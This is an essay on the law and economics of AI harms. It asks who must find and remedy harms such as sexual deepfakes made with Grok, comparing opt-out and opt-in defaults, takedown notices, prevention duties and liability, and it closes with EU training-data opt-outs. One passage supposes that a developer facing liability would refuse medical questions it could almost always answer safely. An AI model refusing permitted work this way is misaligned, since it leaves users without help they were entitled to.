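# Who Must Find AI Harms: Opt-Out and Opt-In Defaults, Takedown Notices and Developers' Duties to Prevent

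## The jobs a rule on AI harm must assign

AI systems can harm people, for example by sexualising their photographs, copying their writing, giving them dangerous advice or unfairly rejecting their job applications. Laws on such harms differ in what they forbid and in who has to find and deal with the harm. Some leave the person harmed to find it and then object, report it or sue. Others require the company behind the system to ask permission beforehand, or to look for the harm itself and prevent it. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Any of these bills that concerns a harm determines who does this work, even if only by leaving it to the victim.

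A developer builds an AI model or system. A deployer puts one to use and may not have built it, like an employer that screens applicants with software it bought. A platform hosts or spreads what its users post. An affected party is a person or organisation that an AI system harms, whether or not they use it. A bystander is an affected party who has no dealings with the system or its operator. One business can fill several of these roles. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the chatbot Grok and runs it inside the social network X. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), this arrangement let a stranger take a photo from someone's post, sexualise it and circulate the result without leaving the network.

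### One picture, from creation to remedy

In an invented case, a primary-school teacher named Ruth puts a holiday photograph of herself online. A man she has never met copies it, uploads it to a website that offers AI image editing and asks for a version without clothes. The website (the deployer) runs on a model that it licenses from a larger company (the developer). Seconds later the man has a realistic nude, which he posts under Ruth's name on a forum (the platform). Ruth is a bystander who has never heard of the deployer, the developer or the platform.

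The companies could have prevented the picture at several points. The law firm Berger Montague lists the usual ones in its *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI. A developer can leave sexual images out of the data from which a model learns. It can hire outsiders to attack its safeguards before release (red teaming). Software can screen the user's request and refuse it, and the standing instructions that accompany every request can forbid such pictures. A classifier, a program that sorts images, can inspect the finished picture and withhold it. The firm alleges that xAI neglected these precautions. That is one side's account, but the list is useful whoever wins because none of these safeguards requires Ruth to do anything.

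Once the picture is on the forum, almost any response to it requires Ruth to act, and she must first notice it. She doesn't read the forum. Mallory Jones was in a similar position. A man turned her Instagram photos into sexual deepfakes and posted them with her name on several pornography sites, and she didn't know for more than seven months. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office included her account in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a brief defending a state law discussed later in this section. The brief draws on testimony that the law's supporters chose, so it is good evidence of what can happen to a victim but not of how often it happens.

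How soon people notice the harm depends a good deal on whether they use the service. Four people are suing xAI in San José over sexualised images, and three of them use X, where Grok posted its altered pictures publicly. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* reports that two of the three found theirs the day after posting the original photo. The fourth plaintiff does not appear to use X, and nobody shared her images there. She found out when someone told her that her father had been arrested.

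The next job is tracing the harm to its source. Ruth may want to know who made the picture and which system he used, and the forum post may reveal neither. More than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is, according to testimony in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's brief. Noticing and tracing a harm together make up the detection burden, which costs money. Megan Hurley, one of more than 80 women whose photographs a single acquaintance had altered, told legislators that she missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt while trying to recover and to help identify and notify the others.

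Ruth must then prove her case, and how much she must prove depends on what she asks for. To get a post removed, she may need to show only that the picture depicts her and she never agreed to it. To win damages from the website, she must also show that its tool made the picture, which is hard if the file has no mark of its origin. Reporting is a separate job. She has to find the right form at the right company, and do the same everywhere the picture has spread.

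Stopping the harm can mean removing one copy, removing all of them, or preventing the tool from making more. A successful report to the forum removes one copy. Jessica Guistolise, another of the women in the Minnesota case, still doesn't know where her images are and expects to have to tell prospective employers about them.

The last job is compensation. Even victims who have found a company to sue can spend months on preliminary disputes. xAI wants to move the San José case to Texas, arguing that the three X users accepted terms of service that require it. It also asked to pause the case during related criminal proceedings, and tried unsuccessfully to overturn an order that lets the plaintiffs use pseudonyms. That order matters because a victim who must use her real name in a lawsuit about a sexual image may reasonably decide not to sue.

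### The reporting chain

A rule that relies on reports works only if several of these jobs get done in sequence, and some cases drop out at each step. Suppose that half of all people in Ruth's position ever find out about the picture. Of those, 30% report it. Platforms remove the picture after 90% of reports. Removal averts 40% of the harm that the picture would otherwise have done, since by then people have seen it and some have saved copies. Each share applies only to what the previous step left, so the shares multiply:

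0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.054

Out of 1,000 pictures, victims learn of 500, 150 are reported and 135 are removed. If every picture would have done the same amount of harm, and removal prevents 40% of it, the rule averts 5.4% of the total. All four shares are invented, so the exact result means nothing, but the shares would multiply in the same way under a real rule.

The rule in this example averts 5.4% of the harm, although the platform honours nine reports in ten and would look well run if judged on reports alone. Honouring every report would raise the harm averted to just 6%. If every victim found out and nothing else changed, it would double to 10.8%. If instead everyone who now finds out reported, it would be 18%. Even with perfect discovery, reporting and removal, the rule could avert no more than 40%, because the rest of the harm happens before the picture comes down.

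Real cases depart from this formula in both directions. Late discovery keeps people out of the chain and also reduces the harm that removal can prevent. The fake pictures of Mallory Jones had each drawn hundreds of thousands of views, which no takedown can undo. On the other hand, a victim is probably more likely to learn of a widely seen picture, so the pictures that get reported may account for a disproportionate share of the harm. One discovery can also lead to many others, as it did for the women in Minnesota. The formula also leaves out deterrence, since some men may never make the picture if they expect someone to report it.

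The volume of images also makes it difficult to rely on reports. Berger Montague cites a New York Times review of 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days around the start of 2026. By the newspaper's conservative estimate, at least 1.8 million probably contained sexualised imagery of women. Each report deals with one picture or one victim, whereas a change to the tool affects every later request. In the invented example, a filter that blocked 6% of attempts would avert more harm than the whole reporting system if the people it blocked gave up. Many might not, because other tools are available. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told Minnesota legislators that more than 24 million people had used "nudify" apps in a single month.

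### Four tools

Legislators have four main tools for handing out these jobs.

A **permission default** determines what a company may do with a person's work, image or data when that person has neither agreed nor objected. Under an opt-out default, the use is lawful until the person objects, while under an opt-in default it is unlawful until the person agrees. For Ruth, opting out might mean adding her face to a register of people whom image tools may not undress, if she had heard of the register. An opt-in default would require the website to get consent from Ruth herself, not from the man using the site, before it used her photograph. In one study that RAINN cited, fewer than half of nudify apps even asked whether the user had consent.

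**Notice and takedown** requires a service to remove material after someone reports it. Under copyright law's version, a service that meets set conditions gets a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images when notified. Ruth would need to know only where the picture is, not which AI system made it.

A **prevention duty** requires a company to act against a harm before anyone reports it, with safeguards like those in the complaint against xAI. **Liability after harm** lets the affected party sue for damages. The company chooses its own precautions and must pay if they fail, which is supposed to make it careful.

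| Tool | Noticing and tracing | Proving and reporting | Stopping the harm | Compensating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, opt-out | Affected party | Affected party, by objecting | Developer or deployer, after the objection | Not covered |
| Permission, opt-in | Developer or deployer, which must find whom to ask | Developer or deployer, which must show it has consent | Developer or deployer, by not going ahead without consent | Not covered |
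| Notice and takedown | Affected party | Affected party, by sending a notice | Platform, after the notice | Not covered |
| Prevention duty | Developer, deployer or platform | Regulator, if the company breaks the duty | Developer, deployer or platform, before any report | Not covered |
| Liability after harm | Affected party | Affected party, in court | The company, if damages or a court order move it to act | The company, if it loses |

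The table shows how each tool works when it is used alone and everyone obeys the law. If a company ignores an opt-in default, someone still has to catch the violation, and that job often falls back on the affected party. The table also doesn't show who should have each job. Economists' standard test assigns it to whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost.

People use "opt-out" in two senses, which causes some confusion. In the narrow sense, it is a permission default, such as a developer's freedom to train on a novel until the novelist objects. In the broad sense, it is any rule under which nothing happens until the affected party acts. Notice and takedown is an opt-out rule in the broad sense, and so is liability, although neither concerns permission. The narrow sense is safer for drafting, because a legislature could require opt-in consent for training data and still leave every victim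 of a deepfake to find and report it alone.

Actual statutes mix these tools. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, the law that the state's brief defends, has been in force since 1 August 2026. It imposes a prevention duty by forbidding anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person, unless doing so takes technical skill from the user. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation. The law also imposes liability, so the person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual losses and for punitive damages. The website could breach this law without Ruth noticing anything, but to be paid she would still have to notice the harm, trace it and prove it.

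The Minnesota law applies regardless of permission, and critics have objected to that. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argued that the ban could reach people who edit pictures of themselves. xAI is challenging the law as a violation of free speech. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues but did not decide the free-speech question, as MLex reported in *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota by then. A prevention duty is meant to make developers change their products in advance, but this change does not show how many harmful pictures the law has prevented.

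### Who answers for what an AI system makes

The table does not address whether liability should fall on the company or its user. xAI took a position in July 2026 by suing a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, while other plaintiffs were arguing in court that xAI itself was responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

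In the United States, the answer depends partly on *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It generally protects the forum from a suit over what the man posted about Ruth. Whether it protects the image-editing website is disputed, because the statute counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content as a provider of that content, and the AI system produced the picture from the photograph and request the man supplied.

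Courts often ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, one of the tests described in Cistulli's *Generative AI Meets Section 230*. The answer can decide whether Section 230 protects the service, as two rulings by the same judge on the same day in March 2026 show. Both concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck* the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written and illustrated parts of the advertisements, and the judge refused Meta the protection of Section 230. In *Suddeth* the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Meta won. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests one reading of *Bouck*, in which the statute protects material that a model merely repeats but not new material that it generates. That reading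 would favour Ruth against the website. But the judge dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the claims, so its view of Section 230 remains a trial court's ruling on unproven allegations.

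## Who can find and prevent the harm most cheaply

Section 230 makes a company's liability depend largely on who provided the content. Economists who study accident law ask instead who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In Ruth's case that was the man who uploaded her photograph, since not uploading it would have cost him nothing. The website could have stopped him with a filter, which costs money. Ruth could have protected herself only by keeping every picture of herself offline, and even then a friend might have posted one.

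Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned this idea into a legal test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). Under their test, a court asks which party is in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. That party should be strictly liable, meaning that it pays for the harm without any proof that it was careless. The court only has to choose who should decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, rather than decide that itself. The chosen party has a reason to decide well because it pays for its mistakes.

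Under the more usual rule of negligence, the court does the calculation itself. In a common version, a company is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. To apply this test to an image filter, a court must learn what filters cost and how well they worked at the time, which the company knows but the victim doesn't.

Leaving the search to victims is expensive because people have to search before they know whether they are victims. Suppose that ten million people have photographs online and that strangers sexualise 1,000 of them each month. If all ten million search once a month, and each search takes 50 cents' worth of time, they spend $5 million worth of time a month to find the pictures, without preventing any of them.

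Stopping the man who uploaded the photograph would still cost the least, but the law may be unable to reach him. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) points out that people who do harm through online services are often anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if he can't pay what a court would order, or is out of its reach. The threat of damages does little to deter him, so it matters who can prevent the harm at the next lowest cost, which is often the service he used.

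### When lawsuits are enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell compared liability after harm with safety rules that apply in advance, such as a duty to prevent harm. He argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer can pay, how likely the wrongdoer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

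Liability usually makes better use of what companies know than regulation does. A company tends to know better than a regulator how its product fails and what a fix would cost, so a legislature can let it choose its own precautions and make it pay for the harm that remains. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only when someone sues, while a regulator pays its inspectors whether or not anything goes wrong.

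Rules have an advantage over lawsuits when those who cause harm can't pay for it or may never be sued. A man who has only $10,000 loses the same amount whether a court orders him to pay $10,000 or $1 million, so the larger sum doesn't make him more careful. A company that expects to pay for only one in 25 of the harms it causes has an incentive to ignore the other 24 when deciding what precautions to take.

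For sexual deepfakes, these last two considerations are strong reasons not to rely on lawsuits against users, since many victims never learn who made the picture. Liability's advantage in running costs also shrinks somewhat when harms are numerous, because every claim needs lawyers. Spier and Van Loo cite American studies in which victims received between 40 and 57 cents of each dollar defendants paid.

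### A filter that nobody installs

The least-cost test can fail to prevent harm when a company may escape suit, even if the right company is liable and can easily afford to pay damages. Suppose an image service makes 1,000 harmful images a month, each causing $5,000 of harm. A filter costing $200,000 a month would stop 90% of them and, for simplicity, never block a lawful image. Victims notice, trace and prove their harm in 4% of cases, and the company then pays them in full.

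| Each month | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harm to victims | $5,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Damages the company pays | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the filter | $0 | $200,000 |
| Company's total bill | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Harm plus cost of the filter | $5,000,000 | $700,000 |

The filter costs $200,000 and prevents $4.5 million of harm, but it saves the company only $180,000 in damages, so a company that considers only its own costs will not install it.

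The filter pays for itself once the damages it saves equal its cost, which happens at a claim rate of $200,000 ÷ $4.5 million, or 4.4%. For any precaution, the break-even rate is its cost divided by the harm it averts, so a filter that cost a tenth as much would break even at 0.44%. Cheap, effective precautions can therefore still pay for themselves when many victims don't claim, but expensive ones can't.

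The break-even rate also matters to anyone trying to help victims sue. If a free legal service or a mark of origin on every image raised the claim rate from 4% to 5%, the company would install the filter and the harm would fall by $4.5 million a month. Raising the rate from 1% to 3% would compensate more victims but wouldn't prevent any images, because the company still wouldn't install the filter.

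### Multiplying the damages

Courts could also make each claim more expensive. In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell calculate damages by dividing the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay for it. With a 4% chance, damages are 25 times the harm, so each successful victim would receive $125,000 instead of $5,000. Forty such victims a month would cost the company $5 million, equal to the harm it does. The filter would then save the company $4.5 million.

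A much smaller increase in damages, about 12%, would be enough to make the company install this filter, but the full multiplier affects whether it takes further precautions. Suppose another check costs $150,000 a month and stops half of the remaining 100 images, averting $250,000 of harm. At ordinary damages, the check saves the company $10,000, so the company would refuse it even after installing the filter. The company would buy the check if damages were 25 times higher, because it would then save $250,000.

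The formula depends on the share of victims who succeed, which nobody knows because a court would have to count the victims who never came forward. If a court assumed 4%, it would multiply damages by 25. If the true rate were 10%, that multiplier would make the company pay two and a half times the harm it did and push it into precautions that cost more than they save. Large awards also attract more claims, so a multiplier that was right in the first year may be too high in the second.

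The company must also have the money. A start-up with $3 million in the bank can't pay $5 million a month, and raising an award beyond what it can pay doesn't deter it any further. The U.S. Constitution also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and a multiplier of 25 goes well past that. And if nobody discovers a harm, there is no claim to multiply. For cases where victims can't or don't sue, Spier and Van Loo suggest class actions or, ideally, prosecution by a government agency.

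### Keeping, removing or investigating

A company often can't tell harmful images from harmless ones, though the filter example assumed it could. An accusation of fraud may be true, and a nude photograph may show someone who is happy to have it online. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Pengfei Zhang, an economist, modeled this uncertainty for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's 2023 symposium on platform law, *From the DMCA to the DSA*.

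In their model, a platform knows only the probability *p* that an item is harmful. It can keep the item, remove it, or pay to find out whether it is harmful. An item that stays up earns the platform some revenue. It also benefits other people in ways the platform can't charge for, as when someone learns to fix a tap from a video and then teaches a neighbour.

A simplified version shows how the platform chooses. Every item earns it $1. Each harmful item does $50 of harm, and under strict liability the platform pays all of it. An investigation costs $1.50. The platform's expected profit on an item is then:

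- keep: 1 − 50*p*
- remove: 0
- investigate, and keep the item only if it is harmless: (1 − *p*) − 1.50

Investigating an item costs the platform more than the item earns, so the platform never investigates, even when the item is almost certainly harmless. Instead, it removes any item with more than a 2% chance of being harmful, because the expected damages (that chance times $50) then exceed the $1 the item earns. If 100 items each have a 3% chance of being harmful, keeping them would earn $100 but cost an expected $150 in damages. The platform therefore removes them all, including about 97 that are harmless.

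Whether that is a mistake depends on what the items are worth to other people. Suppose each is worth $10 in total, including $1 to the platform. A regulator who counted everybody's gains and losses would want the platform to investigate once *p* passed 3.75%, because the expected saving per item, $40*p* (the $50 of harm less the $10 of lost value), would then exceed the $1.50 cost. The regulator would favour removal without investigation only above 85%, when too few items would be harmless to justify the cost of finding them. The platform removes everything from 2% upwards because it pays for all the harm but receives only a tenth of the benefit.

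Grimmelmann and Zhang show that, in their model, strict liability always makes the platform remove too much. The result requires both uncertainty about which items are harmful and benefits that the platform can't collect. Cheaper investigation reduces the problem. If investigating an item cost 20 cents instead of $1.50, the platform would investigate every item with between about a 0.4% and an 80% chance of being harmful, and most of the harmless items would stay up.

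An immune platform doesn't pay damages for harmful items, so if every item earns it $1, it keeps them all, even those that are 99% likely to be harmful. Real platforms lose money on some material, such as spam, and remove it even when no law requires them to. Grimmelmann and Zhang conclude that an immune platform may remove too little if the harm it ignores outweighs the benefits it ignores, or too much if the reverse is true.

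Liability on notice makes the platform pay only for harmful items that someone has reported. It can combine the advantages of both rules if victims investigate before reporting, because the platform then learns which items are harmful without investigating them itself. But if victims skip the investigation and report everything that might be harmful, notices no longer help the platform tell harmful items from harmless ones, and it goes back to removing whatever exceeds 2%. Grimmelmann and Zhang say that copyright owners often send notices after little or no checking, and suggest making false notices costly or requiring specific evidence with each notice.

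| Rule | What the platform removes in the simplified version | Who pays to find out the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nothing | Nobody |
| Strict liability | Everything above 2% | Nobody, at $1.50 an item |
| Notice, after honest checking | Harmful items that victims report | Victims |
| Notice, without checking | Every reported item above 2% | Nobody |

For AI harms, the model's most doubtful assumption is that each item has one potential victim, who knows as well as the platform does how likely the item is to be harmful (*p*). If she stands to lose $50 and checking costs her $5, she checks whenever *p* is above 10%. But Ruth doesn't know that the item exists, so she has to search for it before she can check it. If the search costs more than the harm she expects to find, she sends no notice, and the platform behaves as it would under immunity, even though the law makes it liable on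 notice.

A badly drafted rule can also discourage platforms from looking for harmful posts. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as responsible for its users' posts partly because it moderated them. Grimmelmann and Zhang show that a platform under such a rule may do better by keeping everything, including material it would otherwise have removed for commercial reasons. Congress passed Section 230 partly to undo that incentive. Spier and Van Loo are much more critical of Section 230, but they too object to judging a company by its past efforts to prevent harm. They want courts to ask what a company was technically and financially able to do.

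### Wrongdoers who cannot pay, and victims who cannot refuse

Hua and Spier's *Holding Platforms Liable* (2025) focuses on the people who post harmful items, whom Grimmelmann and Zhang leave out. In its model, a platform connects users with businesses, some safe and some harmful, and can keep the harmful ones away by raising its price or by paying to detect and block them. If the harmful businesses can pay for all the harm they do, holding them liable is enough to drive them away, and the platform needn't be liable. If they are judgment-proof, the platform may be the only party the law can influence.

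A platform's incentive to prevent harm depends on whether potential victims can refuse the transactions that could harm them. Shoppers who fear defective goods buy less or insist on lower prices, which reduces what the platform can charge sellers, so it has some reason to keep bad sellers out even if it isn't legally liable. Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary, and can even be wasteful, when customers take the whole risk into account and can see the platform's precautions. When customers can't see those precautions, liability helps even if they fully understand the risk.

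The image-editing website loses no business when it harms a bystander like Ruth, who never dealt with it. The case for making a company liable is therefore stronger when its product makes sexualised pictures of strangers than when it gives bad advice to a paying subscriber. But subscribers can rarely inspect how a chatbot's developer tested it, so the developer's wish to keep customers may not be enough to protect them either.

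Hua and Spier find that even when the harm falls on bystanders, the best level of platform liability can be less than the full harm. An example with invented numbers shows why. A harmful advertiser gains $40 from an advertisement that has a 50% chance of doing $100 of harm. The expected harm is $50, which exceeds the gain by $10. Most advertisers are safe. Each of them gains $20 and has a 10% chance of doing the same harm. The platform charges every advertiser $20, the most that a safe one will pay, and the harmful advertisers cannot pay damages.

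Without liability, the platform earns $20 from each harmful advertiser and has no reason to look for them. With full liability, it still earns $20 but expects to pay $50, so it loses $30 on each one it keeps. It would then spend up to $30 to block an advertiser whose removal is worth only $10 to everyone together. The right level of liability here is 60%, because if courts charge the platform $60 for each $100 of harm, it expects to pay $30 and loses $10, which matches the combined loss.

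This result depends on counting the wrongdoer's $40 gain as a benefit. That may be reasonable for a careless advertiser with a useful product. But few legislators would count a man's enjoyment of a fake nude as a benefit to weigh against the harm to the woman in it, and if they don't, this argument for charging less than the full harm no longer holds.

Another argument for lower damages is that harmful content can also benefit innocent users. In an example from Spier and Van Loo, some content does harm of 40, gives users benefits of 15 and earns the platform 30. Its total benefits of 45 exceed the harm, so it should stay up, but a platform that must pay 40 to earn 30 will remove it. If the platform pays only the harm minus the users' benefits, or 25, it will keep the content up. Courts would struggle to measure those benefits. Spier and Van Loo accept that the calculation will be imprecise,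 but argue that it would still be better than the present rule, which in effect sets damages at zero in every case.

### The case against broad immunity

Congress and the courts justified immunity partly by arguing that platforms had enough commercial reasons to keep out wrongdoers. Spier and Van Loo argue that this was bad economics because it leaves out bystanders and the money that platforms make from harmful material. A platform can show advertisements to the viewers a viral deepfake attracts, for example. The justification may also be out of date. Checking every post looked impractical in the 1990s, but platforms now screen users and detect harmful material with automated tools.

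Their main illustration is GirlsDoPorn, a studio that tricked young women into making pornographic videos by promising never to put them online. It then posted them on Pornhub, where its channel drew more than 600 million views. A court awarded 22 of the women $12.8 million, but the studio, which had moved money offshore, declared bankruptcy. Many victims had asked Pornhub to remove the videos, but it left them up, presumably because it expected Section 230 to protect it. The victims had already noticed, traced and reported the harm, but Pornhub, which could have stopped it, had little financial reason to act.

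A damages multiplier would increase the compensation in this case to account for victims who do not sue. By one estimate, the studio had as many as 400 victims. If only 22 of them sue, the multiplier is about 18, which would raise the award's $8.5 million in compensation to roughly $155 million. Spier and Van Loo support an increase of this kind, though they note that courts would not normally allow it in a civil case.

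They prefer negligence liability in most situations, because it gives a platform that has taken reasonable care less reason to remove lawful material. Strict liability could suit extreme dangers such as child sexual abuse material, and a notice requirement could suit harms that a platform can hardly detect by itself.

The usual objection to liability is that it will stop companies from building useful things or from letting people use them. In a white paper seeking a workable reform of Section 230, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) considers it legitimate to worry that weakening the law's protection from liability would reverse some of the internet's gains for the economy and for speech.

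One change to Section 230 supports part of that worry by showing that over-removal does happen. In 2018 Congress opened platforms to some lawsuits over sex trafficking. Some of them responded by removing all related sexual content, including lawful content, and critics said this pushed sex workers into more dangerous ways of finding clients. Spier and Van Loo conclude that the episode calls for more careful liability, such as holding a platform liable only after someone in a video has notified it.

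Liability's effect on innovation is harder to settle. Spier and Van Loo find the evidence mixed, but think that on balance it suggests liability encourages innovation. The evidence, which includes work on medical devices, is mostly about makers of physical products, who collect more of the value their products create than free websites do.

*Platform Liability and Innovation*, by Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, uses a theoretical model of a marketplace where some sellers copy other people's inventions. Making the platform liable for the copies can increase or reduce innovation, depending on how strongly buyers and sellers attract each other to the platform. Removing copies protects inventors from cheap competition, but inventors may also lose customers if fewer products attract fewer buyers. When liability reduces innovation, it leaves the platform, buyers, imitators and inventors all worse off.

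That is a reason not to assume that a rule helps the people it is meant to protect. It is less relevant to Ruth, because the innovators in the model are sellers whose products others copy. The model therefore doesn't show whether an AI developer would build fewer tools if it had to pay for the harm those tools do. The model also leaves out bystanders, who may gain from a rule that makes everyone in the marketplace worse off.

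### From platforms to AI developers

A platform hosts what its users have made, whereas an AI developer's system makes the output itself, so the two companies differ in how much they know about the content. Grimmelmann and Zhang contrast platforms with the people who post on them. A songwriter knows whether she copied a tune, but the platform that hosts her song does not. A developer falls between the two. If it runs the image service, it has the man's request, Ruth's photograph and the finished picture, so it can see that someone wants to undress a real person and has offered no sign of her consent. It is also better placed than any host to know what its model might copy, because it chose the training data. But if a user asks for an article accusing a local politician of fraud, the developer may know no more than a platform would about whether the accusation is true.

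The developer can also act before an output exists. A platform in the model pays $1.50 for every item it investigates, whereas a developer pays once for a change to its system and can spread the cost over every later request. That strengthens the least-cost case for giving the job to large developers, since small ones have fewer requests to spread the same cost over.

Liability on notice works poorly for AI systems because it relies on someone seeing the harmful item and reporting it. A chatbot gives dangerous advice in a private conversation, and a fake nude may never leave the phone of the man who asked for it. The developer also can't take back an answer the user has already read, so a notice can at most lead it to prevent similar answers in future.

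For an AI developer, the danger of over-removal becomes a danger of refusing too many questions. A developer that earned a cent from each medical answer and had to pay for every harmful one might refuse questions it could almost always answer safely. It would refuse fewer if it collected more of the value of its answers. A company that sells subscriptions probably collects more of that value than one that offers a free service, so it is closer to an ordinary manufacturer, for which strict liability works better in these models.

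The platform in Hua and Spier's paper responds to liability by charging more or checking its customers. A developer that runs its own service can do the same, but one that publishes its model for anyone to download can't charge more or check users afterwards, so liability can affect only how it builds the model and whether it publishes it.

Charging more can also drive away harmless users before harmful ones. Spier and Van Loo describe earlier work by Spier and Bruce Hay on gun makers. If criminals will pay more for a gun than hunters will, a price that covers the average harm drives the hunters away first. An image editor could have the same problem if people who want to make fake nude images of strangers will pay more than people who want to touch up holiday photographs. Blocking harmful requests avoids this problem if the filter can recognise them.

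Each of these models has a single company between the wrongdoer and the victim, while Ruth's picture involved a developer, a website and a forum. The website received the request, so it is the obvious place for a filter. But if hundreds of websites license the same AI model, one change by the developer may cost less than hundreds of separate filters. And if those websites are too small to pay damages, Hua and Spier's reasoning about judgment-proof wrongdoers also applies to them and supports placing the duty on the developer.

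## Choosing the default: use until someone objects, or only with permission

Almost nobody wants a stranger to use AI to undress them in a photograph, so a law can require developers to block such requests without asking each person pictured. Training data is harder to regulate because, when a developer copies millions of photographs to train a model, some photographers would refuse, many might not mind, and others would agree for a fee. Lawmakers have to choose a default for the work of those who have said nothing. Because most people say nothing, that default settles most cases, even though everyone remains free to object or agree.

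### Why silence decides

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested how defaults affect organ donation in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not donors unless they signed up (opt-in), and another read that residents were donors unless they declined (opt-out). A third group had to choose without a default. Although switching took almost no effort, 42% of the opt-in group ended up as donors, compared with 82% of the opt-out group. In the group with no default, 79% chose to donate, which was much closer to the opt-out result.

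The same paper compared consent rates across European countries. Where people had to sign up, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) counted as consenting, although the Dutch government had written to more than 12 million people. Where they had to object, the range was 86% (Sweden) to nearly 100%. Most people under either system did nothing, so someone who had never thought about donation counted as willing in Austria and unwilling in Germany. Actual donation rates differed far less, because relatives and hospitals also affect whether a donation takes place. After adjusting for factors such as religion and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in.

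Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share choosing an option from 50% to 75%. The effect varied a lot between studies, and was larger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt they already had what it gave them.

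These studies are mostly about individuals, who often make the choice in seconds. A film studio with a legal department will object within days if it wants to, and a developer will probably use whatever the law allows. Inertia is more likely to affect a self-employed illustrator, so owners with the least time to object probably lose the most under an opt-out default.

There is also no figure for AI training comparable to the 79% who chose to donate when they had no default. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 3% of consultation respondents supported letting developers train on works unless the owner opts out. But most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters, so they show organised opposition rather than what a typical owner would choose.

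A default can decide the outcome even when everyone acts sensibly and nobody sticks with it out of inertia. Suppose a developer wants to use a million photographs, each by a different person. Each photograph adds 5 cents to the value of its model, and finding and asking the owner costs $2. The use does 10 cents' worth of harm to each of the 300,000 owners who dislike it, and objecting takes $1 worth of time. Under an opt-in default, the developer asks nobody and uses nothing, although 700,000 owners wouldn't have minded. Under an opt-out default, nobody objects and the developer uses everything.

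With these numbers opt-out does better, because the developer gains $50,000 and the owners lose $30,000. If the harm were 20 cents each, the owners would lose $60,000 and opt-in would do better. An easy way to object would beat both. If objecting took only 2 cents' worth of time, the 300,000 owners who mind would object, using $6,000 worth of time in total. The developer would gain $35,000 from the other photographs, and none of the objectors' photographs would be in the training data. So the case for an opt-out depends heavily on how easy it is to object and whether objections work.

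*Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), by the economists Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, also gives a reason to set some defaults against the better-informed party, which must then reveal what it knows to get a different result. For AI training, this favours opt-in, because the developer knows which works it wants, while the owner may not know that anyone wants them. But the developer will ask only when a licence is worth more to it than the cost of asking. In the photograph example it isn't, so the developer would reveal nothing.

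### An opt-out, step by step

The European Union adopted an opt-out default in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone copy works for text and data mining. This means analysing digital material automatically to extract information such as patterns and trends. Whoever makes the copies must have lawful access to the works and may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. The exception doesn't apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right, and for online works the reservation must be machine-readable. Rendle, Archer and colleagues (2025), a panel of copyright specialists, noted in *A Thousand Times No* that legislators probably weren't thinking of generative AI.

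An illustrator who sells prints through her own website and doesn't want developers to train on them must first reserve her rights. The usual tool is robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a site crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should avoid. She can add an entry called Google-Extended to refuse AI training by Google and still appear in its search results. Some publishers worry about crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI training, because they could lose search traffic by blocking one.

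Courts have disagreed about whether a rights holder can opt out by writing a reservation into a website's terms of use. LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training, downloaded a photograph from a stock-picture site whose terms prohibited automated programs. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that this prohibition, written in ordinary English, was machine-readable, though its decision rested on another exception. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* contrasts this with the view of an Amsterdam court, which treated a reservation more like an instruction to a machine. In December 2025 Hamburg's higher court ruled that the photographer had not shown that software could act on such a sentence in 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

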